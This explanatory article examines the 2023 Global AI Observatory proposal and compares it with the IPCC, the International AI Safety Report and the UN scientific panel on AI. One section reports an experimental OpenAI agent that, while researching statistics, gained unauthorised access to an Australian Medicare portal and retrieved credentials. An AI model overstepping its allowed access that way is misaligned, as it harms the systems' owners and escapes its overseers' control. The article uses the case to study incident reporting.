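# The Global AI Observatory: a 2023 proposal for an IPCC-style body to monitor AI

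## What was proposed, and the climate panel it was modelled on

The Global AI Observatory (GAIO) is a proposed international body that would gather facts about artificial intelligence and analyse them for governments. Six researchers proposed it in mid-2023, when governments were hurrying to write rules for ChatGPT and similar systems. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to tell governments what climate research has found. Nobody ever founded the observatory. The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but it reviews existing research, which is only part of what the six researchers proposed.

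*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), is the fullest statement of the idea. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a US nonprofit, published it on 6 July 2023. Geoff Mulgan is a professor of public policy, social innovation and collective intelligence at University College London, and Thomas Malone directs the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came from the Collective Intelligence Project, Joshua Tan from the Metagovernance Project and Lewis Hammond from the Cooperative AI Foundation. "Collective intelligence" here means the way large groups pool what they know. The proposal reflects this interest, since thousands of scientists and ordinary citizens would feed the observatory information. The group offered the observatory as something countries could agree on straight away, and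 as a precondition for more serious regulation later.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's authors read published climate research and set out what it supports, how strongly, and where it conflicts, which specialists call scientific assessment. The IPCC does no climate research of its own. Its members are countries, and any state that belongs to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can join. Other organisations can attend as observers.

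Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether they want the report and, if so, set its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected committee of the relevant working group chooses from the nominees and can add experts it knows from their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and returning authors. Each team should normally include at least two authors from developing countries.

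IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature and must justify any use of unpublished material. They must grade their certainty in a standard vocabulary and, where more than one scientific view has serious support, describe the competing views and the arguments for them. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight more, and governments review the summary again. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

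Governments "accept" the long report, which means they regard it as a comprehensive and balanced account but have not debated its wording. They "approve" the summary for policymakers only after delegates have gone through it line by line and agreed on the text. The summary is supposed to be relevant to policy but neutral about it, so it can inform a decision on, say, emissions targets but cannot recommend one.

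Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later, but it also gives them a chance to skew those findings. *Politics of Approval*, a chapter in a scholarly study of the panel, describes the approval session as the last of several chances to influence a report, after the outline, the nomination of authors and the government reviews. Delegations often receive the final draft a day before the session, and sometimes an hour before.

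The IPCC's process is slow. It has prepared six full assessments in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The sixth took from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors. Approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments now also disagree over the timetable. In late 2025, one group wanted the next reports ready for 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement take stock of their progress, while another wanted more time to review the drafts. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that they again failed to agree and settled for a measure that let work continue in 2026.

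### Three versions of the proposal

The proposal exists in at least three differing versions. The earliest with a firm date is an essay by Mulgan and Siddarth in the magazine Noema, dated 29 June 2023 on Noema's page *Geoff Mulgan*. A joint draft must have existed by then, because Mulgan ends the essay by thanking the other five for their work on "the first version of the GAIO proposal". The Carnegie Council text, from a week later, may be that draft or a revision of it.

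MIT's business school published a shorter version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, *The world needs a global AI observatory*. Its place in the sequence is unclear. It says the White House had "recently" proposed an AI Bill of Rights, which happened in October 2022, so some of the wording may be older than the other two texts. Mulgan also writes for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers, but its page *Geoff Mulgan* lists nothing by him from 2023.

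| | Noema essay | Carnegie Council text | MIT Sloan text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 June 2023 | 6 July 2023 | Not established |
| Number of tasks | Six | Six | Four |
| Shared data on spending, uses and so on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy options and model laws | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rules for outside access to AI models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Members | Not specified | Governments, scientific bodies, universities | Governments, scientific bodies, universities |
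| Members nominate contributors | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Faster than the IPCC | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Formal links to other bodies | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

The four tasks common to all three versions are a database of AI incidents, a registry of important AI systems, studies of AI's effects on fields such as jobs and health care, and an annual report. The MIT Sloan text lacks two others, the more important of which is supplying model laws. The longer versions promise to concentrate on facts and leave prescription to governments, but they also offer to supply draft legislation, which is a prescription even if every country is free to ignore it. The MIT Sloan version, which has a subheading about facts rather than prescriptions, avoids this conflict. The task may have been cut for that reason, or only to save space.

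The Noema essay also makes an argument that the others lack. Mulgan lists eight harms from AI, eight areas of life and eight kinds of government response, which give 512 combinations that might each need their own answer. He expected countries to create many different AI regulators, often with broad powers. He intended the observatory to supply them all with information, not to act as a world regulator.

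### Who would belong, and who would do the work

In the Carnegie Council text, Mulgan and colleagues describe a body whose members would include governments, scientific institutions and universities. The members would nominate contributors, considering expertise, range of disciplines and global representation, and contributors' interests would be open to inspection to reveal any conflicts. Scientists would do the main work. Mulgan and colleagues wanted formal links to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology; the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards; UNESCO; and the International Science Council. They also wanted close cooperation with the OECD, which already tracked national AI policies. They named the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India among the powers that the observatory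 would have to win over.

Much of this comes from the IPCC, including the nominated experts, the closeness to governments and the preference for facts over advice, but the membership does not. Only countries can be members of the IPCC, whereas a university could have joined the observatory on terms the proposal did not specify. According to the proposal, a mixed membership would help give GAIO a legitimacy comparable to the IPCC's. But the IPCC's standing with governments owes much to their exclusive power to approve its summaries. Governments could more easily dismiss the observatory's annual report if universities had a vote on it, but without a vote, university membership would be hard to distinguish from the observer status the IPCC already offers.

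Of its changes to the IPCC model, the proposal stressed speed most. It called for quick assessments of new developments and an annual report, with forecasts for technologies two or three years from release. This would require dropping some of the IPCC's steps, but the proposal did not specify which. The IPCC's ordinary minimums are six weeks for expert review, eight for joint review by governments and experts, and another eight for government review of the summary. These reviews take 22 weeks in total, not counting the time needed to write drafts and convene a plenary. That timetable leaves barely enough time for an annual report and too little for a quick assessment of a new model.

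The proposal adds two more features that the IPCC's procedures lack. It would use collective intelligence methods to gather contributions from thousands of people, which it describes as essential for spotting new AI capabilities as they emerge. It would also encourage whistleblowers through a scheme similar to the US government's rewards for employees who report wrongdoing.

The three texts say little about a larger difference. The IPCC reviews published research, while an incident database and a registry would require continuous collection of new data. The IPCC's closest equivalent is its work on greenhouse gas inventories, but it only writes the methods, and each country compiles its own inventory. The IPCC is therefore a good precedent for the observatory's annual report and working groups, but offers little guidance on the database and the registry.

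None of the three versions specifies a budget, a legal form, a host or voting rules. The IPCC has governing principles with separate appendices on reports, finances and elections. Readers would not expect that much detail in a short article meant to start a discussion. But the authors promised both the IPCC's legitimacy and far greater speed, and whether a body can have both depends largely on who has to approve what.

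### Before and after July 2023

Mulgan had earlier proposed a national AI body that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" new technology, in Nesta's *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, which drew lessons from the regulation of human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy. The GAIO text also cites human fertilisation as an example of successful governance, but it proposes a body with different powers. The British commission would have inspected technology directly, while the observatory would mostly have collected and published information about it. The longer versions of the GAIO text add that the observatory would ideally set rules for access to models.

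On 5 July 2023, the day before it published the proposal, the Carnegie Council issued *A Framework for the International Governance of AI*, a plan drawn up with the IEEE in which a Global AI Observatory is one of five parts. The others are a neutral organisation to work out which standards have won wide acceptance, a body with limited enforcement powers, a set of methods for certifying compliance, and technical tools for auditing AI systems. The plan drew on two expert workshops that June, one at UNESCO in Paris and one at the ITU in Geneva. Mulgan is listed as a participant, though the Council notes that taking part did not imply endorsement.

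The observatory in this framework is closer to an oversight body than the one Mulgan and his co-authors described. Its reports, updated in near real time, would help others judge whether AI systems comply with agreed standards. It would keep four registries, covering harmful incidents, new and expected applications, each system's testing and deployment history, and the origins of data, code and models. The framework does not mention model laws. The drafters partly answered the question of who would host the observatory. A new global body would take time to create, so they suggested that an existing neutral organisation could run it in the meantime. They conceded that the framework "begs countless questions", including how to keep such a body neutral and who would settle disagreements.

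The relationship between the two documents is somewhat unclear. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos write in *International AI Institutions* (2023), their review of proposals for international AI bodies, that Mulgan and his co-authors "have since incorporated" GAIO into the Carnegie Council framework. But the framework was published a day earlier than GAIO, and the Council credits it to itself and the IEEE. The two texts share several phrases, including one about technologies "likely to go live in the succeeding two to three years", so whoever drafted one had most likely seen the other before publication.

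On 7 July, in Carnegie Council's *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023), the Council's Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen called for the immediate creation of a GAIO to coordinate the many organisations then entering the field. On 29 September the Council sent the framework and the full GAIO text to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy as part of Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). The submission also contains the abstract of a paper by Wallach, Anka Reuel and Kaspersen proposing an observatory "in line with Mulgan et al." to do work that existing institutions were not doing.

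In her own essay in the same submission, Kaspersen lists an incident database, a hub for monitoring high-impact systems and an annual report as separate items, and adds that one organisation need not run them all. Mulgan and his co-authors, by contrast, had wanted a single organisation to perform these functions, and had named "multiple unconnected efforts" as the greatest risk.

The proposal drew a modest response outside the Carnegie Council. The Brazilian site Outras Palavras published a Portuguese translation of the essay by Mulgan and Siddarth (2023) on 11 July. Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research, referred to the observatory in *The Forever Crisis*, his 2024 book on how global governance might adapt to growing complexity. Mulgan continued to write about institutions in general, publishing the book *When Science Meets Power*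 in 2024 and, in February 2025, a Project Syndicate commentary on how to design more agile and trustworthy public bodies.

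## The six tasks of the observatory

The six tasks that Mulgan and colleagues set for the observatory involve monitoring, scientific assessment and policy advice. The incident database, the registry of AI systems and the shared data on spending and uses are monitoring tasks, which require continually collecting new facts, many of them from companies that would prefer to keep them private. The working groups on jobs, health and other fields would do scientific assessment, as the IPCC does. Supplying model laws is policy advice. The annual report would combine all three kinds of work, because it was to cover trends, forecasts and the choices facing governments.

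Scientists can assess published research with little more than time and a good reputation, but monitoring AI requires either companies' cooperation or the legal power to compel it. The proposal gave the observatory no such power. Most of the gaps that remain in 2026 are in monitoring.

### A standardised incident database

Mulgan and his co-authors wanted one global database of "critical interactions between AI systems and the real world". Each report would record what the system was for, how people were using it, what happened, and some information about how its developer had trained and tested it. Their main example was the risk that AI might help someone create a dangerous pathogen. Mulgan and Siddarth added a more ordinary example, Rotterdam's misuse of an algorithm in welfare payments. They also hoped that standard reports would make governments less likely to misread one another during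 an AI arms race.

Such a database needs a rule for what to include, and specialists disagree about the basic terms. In the narrow sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both as incidents and use "hazard" for a flaw that has not yet led to any event. The OECD uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm, including most near misses. So a near miss might be an incident in one database and a hazard in another. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

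They also set out seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make:

- whether the aim is to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible
- who files reports, and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether the law requires reports
- who gets to know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

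The GAIO proposal settles few of these questions. Its examples cover both safety and rights, and the recipient was clearly meant to share what it learned. The proposal does not specify whether anyone would be required to file, or who.

Whether a reporting system aims for learning or accountability affects most of the other choices in its design. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and concluded that systems rarely manage both. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer a report. The observatory could not have fined anyone, which suits a system built for learning, but it would have depended on companies' goodwill for the reports they least want to write.

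Those industries also tend to collect reports through several channels, since different people see different failures. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. A central AI database could copy this by taking reports from developers, business users and the public in one standard format.

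The closest thing to a global database in 2026 is the OECD's incident monitor, which relies on news reports. The monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In 2025 it was adding about 330 incident reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. It provides good coverage of what journalists notice, but it cannot include events that companies have kept to themselves, and news stories seldom explain how a developer tested its model. When the OECD launched the monitor, it acknowledged that the world still needed a central repository and a shared method of reporting. It has since published a common reporting framework, which does not oblige anyone to report.

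Volunteers and nonprofits run other databases, the best known being the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit cases and editors filter them. Wei and Heim found that these databases often lack the details engineers would need to prevent a repeat, and that they have little support from industry or government.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national regulators, normally within 15 days. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Near misses do not qualify, and the reports do not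 go into a database shared with the rest of the world.

China was the only other jurisdiction Wei and Heim identified as having a mandate for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Its rules require companies to report illegal content to the government. California and New York have since passed reporting laws aimed mainly at catastrophic risks.

### What a report on the Medicare breach would have held

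In June 2026, while training and evaluating an experimental AI agent, OpenAI asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

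The table shows how a GAIO report might have looked. The facts come mostly from Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), and the dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Field | In the GAIO proposal? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | Yes | Experimental model for use inside OpenAI, not intended for release |
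| Use at the time | Yes | Researching public statistics during training and evaluation |
| Training and testing details | Yes | Ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products |
| Consequences | Yes | Access to non-public files and aggregate statistics; no sign of access to individual medical records |
| Organisation affected | Not mentioned | Services Australia, which runs the portal |
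| Dates | Not mentioned | Breach on 19 June; OpenAI had documented it by 12 August; notice sent on 10 September |
| Corrections | Not mentioned | OpenAI first reported no evidence of access to credentials, and later said the model had retrieved some |
| Response | Not mentioned | Tighter network restrictions and more monitoring at OpenAI |

The corrections field matters because accounts of an event can change. OpenAI's account of what its model had taken changed within three weeks, and a database that accepted only one report per event would have preserved the wrong version.

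Only OpenAI could have filed the first report, because nobody else knew until September. Services Australia could have added a second report later, describing the effects on its own systems. A useful rule would therefore have to require the developer to report, even when someone else in another country is harmed, and set a deadline that runs from when the developer finds out. It would also have to keep technical details confidential until the victim had fixed the weakness.

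Even a strict rule would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which came to light in a review of past training and evaluation runs. It took about 29 more to tell Australia, which it did by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia did not notice the message until the next day, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. A 15-day deadline and an official contact point in each country would have saved perhaps three weeks, but they would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

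None of the existing systems would have done better. The OECD's monitor had nothing to detect before the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach on 23 September. The EU's definition of a serious incident probably would not have covered the breach even if the portal had been in Europe. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregate statistics. The breach was mainly useful to other governments as a warning, which is the usual argument for collecting reports of near misses.

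Australia now intends to make reporting compulsory. A government review recommended that officials "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted this recommendation, although EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no new duty. Ministers also plan a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would be a national system designed for accountability, with the drawback that Wei and Heim describe.

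The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 comes closest to an international promise to share alerts. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither the United States nor China. The signatories say they are committed to information sharing and early warning in general, but in the specific clause they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline or reporting format, and names no body to receive the alerts. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

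### A registry of crucial AI systems

The observatory would also have kept an official list of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. Mulgan and his co-authors proposed ranking them by the number of people affected, the hours people spend interacting with them, and the stakes. They did not explain how to combine the three, although the choice greatly affects the ranking.

| System | People affected | Hours of interaction | Stakes |
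|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market chatbot | Hundreds of millions | Enormous | Low in most conversations, grave in a few |
| Welfare-fraud algorithm | Tens of thousands in one city | Almost none | High for each person: income, and the risk of an investigation |
| Powerful model used only by its developer | A few thousand staff, at first sight | Modest | Possibly very high, but hard for outsiders to judge |

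The chatbot qualifies under any formula. Rotterdam's algorithm, which scored around 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of fraud, is a harder case. The recipients never used it and many did not know it existed, so its hours of interaction were close to zero. The algorithm would drop to the bottom of the list if the observatory multiplied the three scores, but if one high score were enough, it would qualify because its stakes were high.

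The internal model would also have to qualify on stakes alone, because it has few users and an agent that works overnight without supervision adds no person-hours. The OpenAI model in the Medicare case was one such model. Before June 2026, an official counting users would have had no reason to list it and would probably not have known it existed. OpenAI held the evidence about its stakes, such as test results and the access the company had given it. So for the systems that may matter most, the registry would have relied on developers to judge how dangerous their own models were.

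Measuring the model itself would avoid part of this problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, however many people use it. This test is crude and would miss the Rotterdam algorithm, but a developer can apply it without predicting the consequences. A workable registry would probably need both a threshold like this and the proposal's three criteria.

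Mulgan and his co-authors cited a precedent for the idea, writing that "Singapore already has a registry". This looks mistaken, or at least loosely worded. Singapore's best-known AI scheme at the time was AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit that companies use to test their own systems against a set of principles. It produces a report for the company and its customers, not an official list of the country's AI systems. Better precedents included the registers of city government algorithms that Amsterdam and Helsinki had published since 2020, the national register that the Netherlands had opened in late 2022, and China's requirement, in force since 2022, that companies file details of their recommendation algorithms.

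The nearest counterpart in 2026 is the EU's planned database of high-risk systems. Under the AI Act, providers must enter details including each system's name, purpose and status, and public authorities must register their use of such systems. A welfare algorithm like Rotterdam's would probably have to appear there. The database does not include how many people a system affects, and its entries on policing and migration are not public. It also does not cover models that a company only tests or uses for research. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

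The Paris Call might eventually provide evidence about models' capabilities, and so about the stakes, that the EU's database lacks. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them.

### Shared data, and studies of AI's effects

The third task was to compile basic facts about AI, such as who spends how much, where, in which fields and for what uses. Mulgan and his co-authors did not specify who would supply the data. They accepted that many sources already existed, but complained that nobody had combined them in an accessible form and that much about investment remained opaque.

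Stanford University's AI Index, now in its 2026 edition, addresses much of the first complaint. It is a free annual report that compiles figures on private investment, new models, research, hiring and legislation, broken down by country where possible. It does less about the second, since its compilers have no right to see company accounts. Figures for the cost of training a particular model, for example, are usually outsiders' estimates. An observatory would have had the same problem unless governments made companies disclose more.

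For the fourth task, working groups would have studied AI's effects on labour markets, education, the media and health care. They were to gather data, interpret it and make forecasts, for example about how language models would change jobs and skills. They would have measured benefits as well as harms, including the economic value of AI products and the effects of AI-driven social media on mental health and political polarisation.

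Missing data is less often the main obstacle here than in the monitoring tasks. Unemployment figures are public, but they don't measure how many people would have had jobs without AI. Economists have to infer that by comparing occupations, firms or regions, and they often disagree about the answer. Working groups could have set out these disagreements and judged which studies deserved most weight. The AI Index has chapters on the economy and education but mostly reports indicators, and the UN AI panel now reviews such research for governments. Anthropic and OpenAI have published analyses of what people use their chatbots for, based on data no outside group could collect, but each company covers its own product and decides what to release.

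### Model laws and an annual report

The fifth task was to offer governments policy options and, potentially, help with drafting laws. Mulgan and his co-authors cited as examples Co-Develop, a fund that helps countries build digital public infrastructure such as payment and identity systems, and the IAEA, whose lawyers publish model provisions on nuclear safety and help governments adapt them. A country with few specialists could similarly adapt a model clause on, say, incident reporting to its own legal system. As of 2026, the OECD's policy observatory comes closest to this role, with a catalogue of what countries have already done, but the catalogue leaves the drafting to governments.

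The observatory's main public output was to be an annual report covering the year's major issues and patterns, the decisions facing governments, and rolling predictions about technologies likely to come into use within two or three years. The AI Index, which the proposal suggests building on, mainly records the past year. The International Telecommunication Union also publishes an annual review focused on governance, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

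Forecasting would have been the most demanding part. A first report in late 2023 would have had to look ahead to late 2025 or 2026, and so anticipate AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The word "rolling" suggests that each edition would update the previous predictions. The observatory could then have published a record of which ones came true, which would have helped governments decide whether to trust the next set.

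### Thousands of contributors, and rewards for whistleblowers

Mulgan and his co-authors added two methods to the IPCC model, mass contributions and rewards for whistleblowers, and both could help an observatory get around the secrecy of AI companies. Contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens might reveal new capabilities, since developers do not always know what a model can do until many people have tried it. The proposal did not describe how to collect these contributions, but an observatory could follow the volunteer incident databases, in which anyone can submit a case and editors check it.

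Evidence from medicine supports the idea. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others. Members of the public would be good at spotting a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but they could contribute almost nothing about a model that its developer has never released.

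Whistleblowers could fill that gap. From mid-August 2026, and perhaps earlier, some OpenAI employees knew about the Medicare breach while the Australian government did not. One of them could have told the observatory, if it had existed and offered enough protection. A reward would have been a further incentive. The best known of the US schemes that the proposal wanted to imitate is run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when their evidence leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

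That scheme is funded by fines, which the observatory would have had no power to impose. It would have needed a separate fund, or an agreement with national regulators to share the fines they collected. It would also have needed governments to protect informants from dismissal and lawsuits, which an international body cannot do alone. The governments that signed the Paris Call have promised part of this by committing to confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation, but they did not offer rewards.

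## Other IPCC-style proposals and the UN panel that was created

Mulgan and his co-authors were far from the only people who wanted an IPCC for AI. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals for new international bodies and sorted them into seven models, according to what each body would do:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
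- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

They classify the observatory as a scientific consensus-building body. Such a body makes governments and the public more aware of an issue and establishes what scientists agree on. It supplies "a basic knowledge base" for decisions but does not issue recommendations or try to get countries to agree on a response.

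GAIO's working groups and annual report fit this description well, and its shared data fits loosely. Its model laws would fit better under coordination of policy and regulation. The incident database and the registry are harder to place because they are monitoring tasks.

Maas and Villalobos mention a better precedent for that part of the work, the World Meteorological Organization, which monitors the weather and shares the results. They list it as a promising model that other writers had neglected. The comparison is imperfect because companies hold most of the information about AI and often gain from keeping it private, whereas national weather services own their instruments and benefit from sharing their readings.

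### Nine versions of the idea

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. This first attempt at an IPCC for AI became the Global Partnership on AI, a group of like-minded governments that started in 2020 with 15 members, not including China. It convened experts to write reports on subjects such as responsible AI, and joined forces with the OECD in 2024.

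Two contemporary papers supported the original plan. Nicolas Miailhe wanted a large, global group of experts to inform governments' discussions. Luke Kemp and his co-authors wanted a panel that would measure and forecast progress in AI, with a full assessment every three years and quick studies of urgent issues in between. This schedule was an early proposal for keeping up with the pace of AI development, and it resembles what the UN later chose.

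Most of the other proposals date from 2023. Joseph Bak-Coleman and his co-authors proposed the broadest one, a panel that would study search engines, online banking and social media as well as language models. They hoped it would have enough leverage to persuade companies to share important data. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a scientific body, independent of governments, to advise on questions as basic as what AI is.

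In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to assess the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. They wanted broad geographic representation in its decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in its working groups. Because there was little research to assess, they suggested that the commission also hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more.

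Ho and colleagues' proposal differs from GAIO mainly in dividing the work among several bodies. Besides the commission, one organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance, another would spread access to AI, and a third would do safety research. The commission could then concentrate on the science. Mulgan and his co-authors gave GAIO assessment, monitoring and legal help together, which would have made it more useful to a small country with few experts but harder to keep neutral.

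In October 2023, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. Suleyman ran an AI company at the time, and Eric Schmidt had run Google. They wanted computer scientists to lead the panel, which would neither do primary research nor propose policies. But they also wanted it to address the question "What is being deployed where and by whom?", which can't be answered from published research. They expected companies to report to a panel the companies trusted, and said it could otherwise aggregate public information.

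On 30 March 2024, Apollo Research (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, called for a UN AI Observatory in comments on a UN advisory body's interim report. The observatory would improve the science of testing AI models, connect national bodies such as AI safety institutes through a protected channel, and track harms, near misses and incidents across borders. The tracking system is the part most similar to GAIO's incident database. Apollo wanted it to supplement existing efforts and support rapid responses to critical incidents, whereas Mulgan and his co-authors mainly wanted governments to learn from the reports.

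| Proposal | Year | Scope | Who would belong | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-Canadian panel | 2018 | AI in general | Governments | Assessments on the IPCC model |
| Miailhe's panel | 2018 | AI in general | A large, worldwide group of experts | Advice for governments' discussions |
| Kemp and others' panel | 2019 | Progress in AI, its uses and effects | Governments | Assessments every three years, with quick studies in between |
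| Bak-Coleman and others' panel | 2023 | Information technology, including AI | Governments | Studies of effects on society and nature |
| GAIO | 2023 | AI in general | Governments, scientific bodies, universities | Annual report, studies, incident database, registry, shared data, model laws |
| Commission on Frontier AI | 2023 | Advanced AI | Governments, with scientists in working groups | Expert assessments |
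| Bremmer and Suleyman's body | 2023 | The nature of AI and the policy problems it raises | Independent scientists | Reports to inform negotiations |
| International Panel on AI Safety | 2023 | Capabilities, risks and timelines | Computer scientists from many countries | Regular evaluations |
| UN AI Observatory | 2024 | Model testing and incidents | Technical and other staff | Research exchange, links between safety institutes, incident tracking |

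GAIO has the longest list of outputs, and it is the only one of the nine with model laws or an official registry.

Maas and Villalobos cautioned that governments increasingly prefer extending existing institutions to founding new ones. Events since then partly support this view. Governments have backed an international report with no permanent organisation to support it, and a new panel within the UN that must rely on existing resources and donations.

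### The International AI Safety Report

The report came first. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, two weeks after Suleyman and Schmidt's article. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, also helped propose the Commission on Frontier AI.

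More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. A team of over 30 wrote it, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft. The report names China among the nominating countries, but not the United States. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed it. The writers had the final say over the content, so governments had no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Lewis Hammond, one of the six people who proposed GAIO, was an informal reviewer.

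The report makes no policy recommendations and covers a narrower field than GAIO would have. It deals only with general-purpose AI, and the second edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Partly to complement the new UN panel, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered.

The report follows Mulgan and his co-authors' proposal in one respect, by including scenarios for AI capabilities up to 2030. These draw on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. The writers considered it plausible that progress would slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Such a wide range is honest, but it gives governments little basis for planning.

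### The UN panel's mandate and members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI panel, on 26 August 2025. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets its rules. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, as GAIO's contributors would have done.

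The panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter thematic briefs. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day annual meeting of governments and others, where the panel presents its report.

The UN General Assembly limited both the panel and the dialogue to civilian AI. Mulgan and his co-authors had also wanted their incident database to make governments less likely to misread one another in an AI arms race, and the limit excludes that use. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate, provided the contributions are public.

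The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates after an open call, and the Assembly voted on them as a single list in February 2026. It appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States objected to the panel itself. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The panel has two American members, despite their government's vote, and two Chinese members. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it.

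The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, but the Assembly may decide during the session that opens in September 2027 whether to continue the panel.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety. It represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

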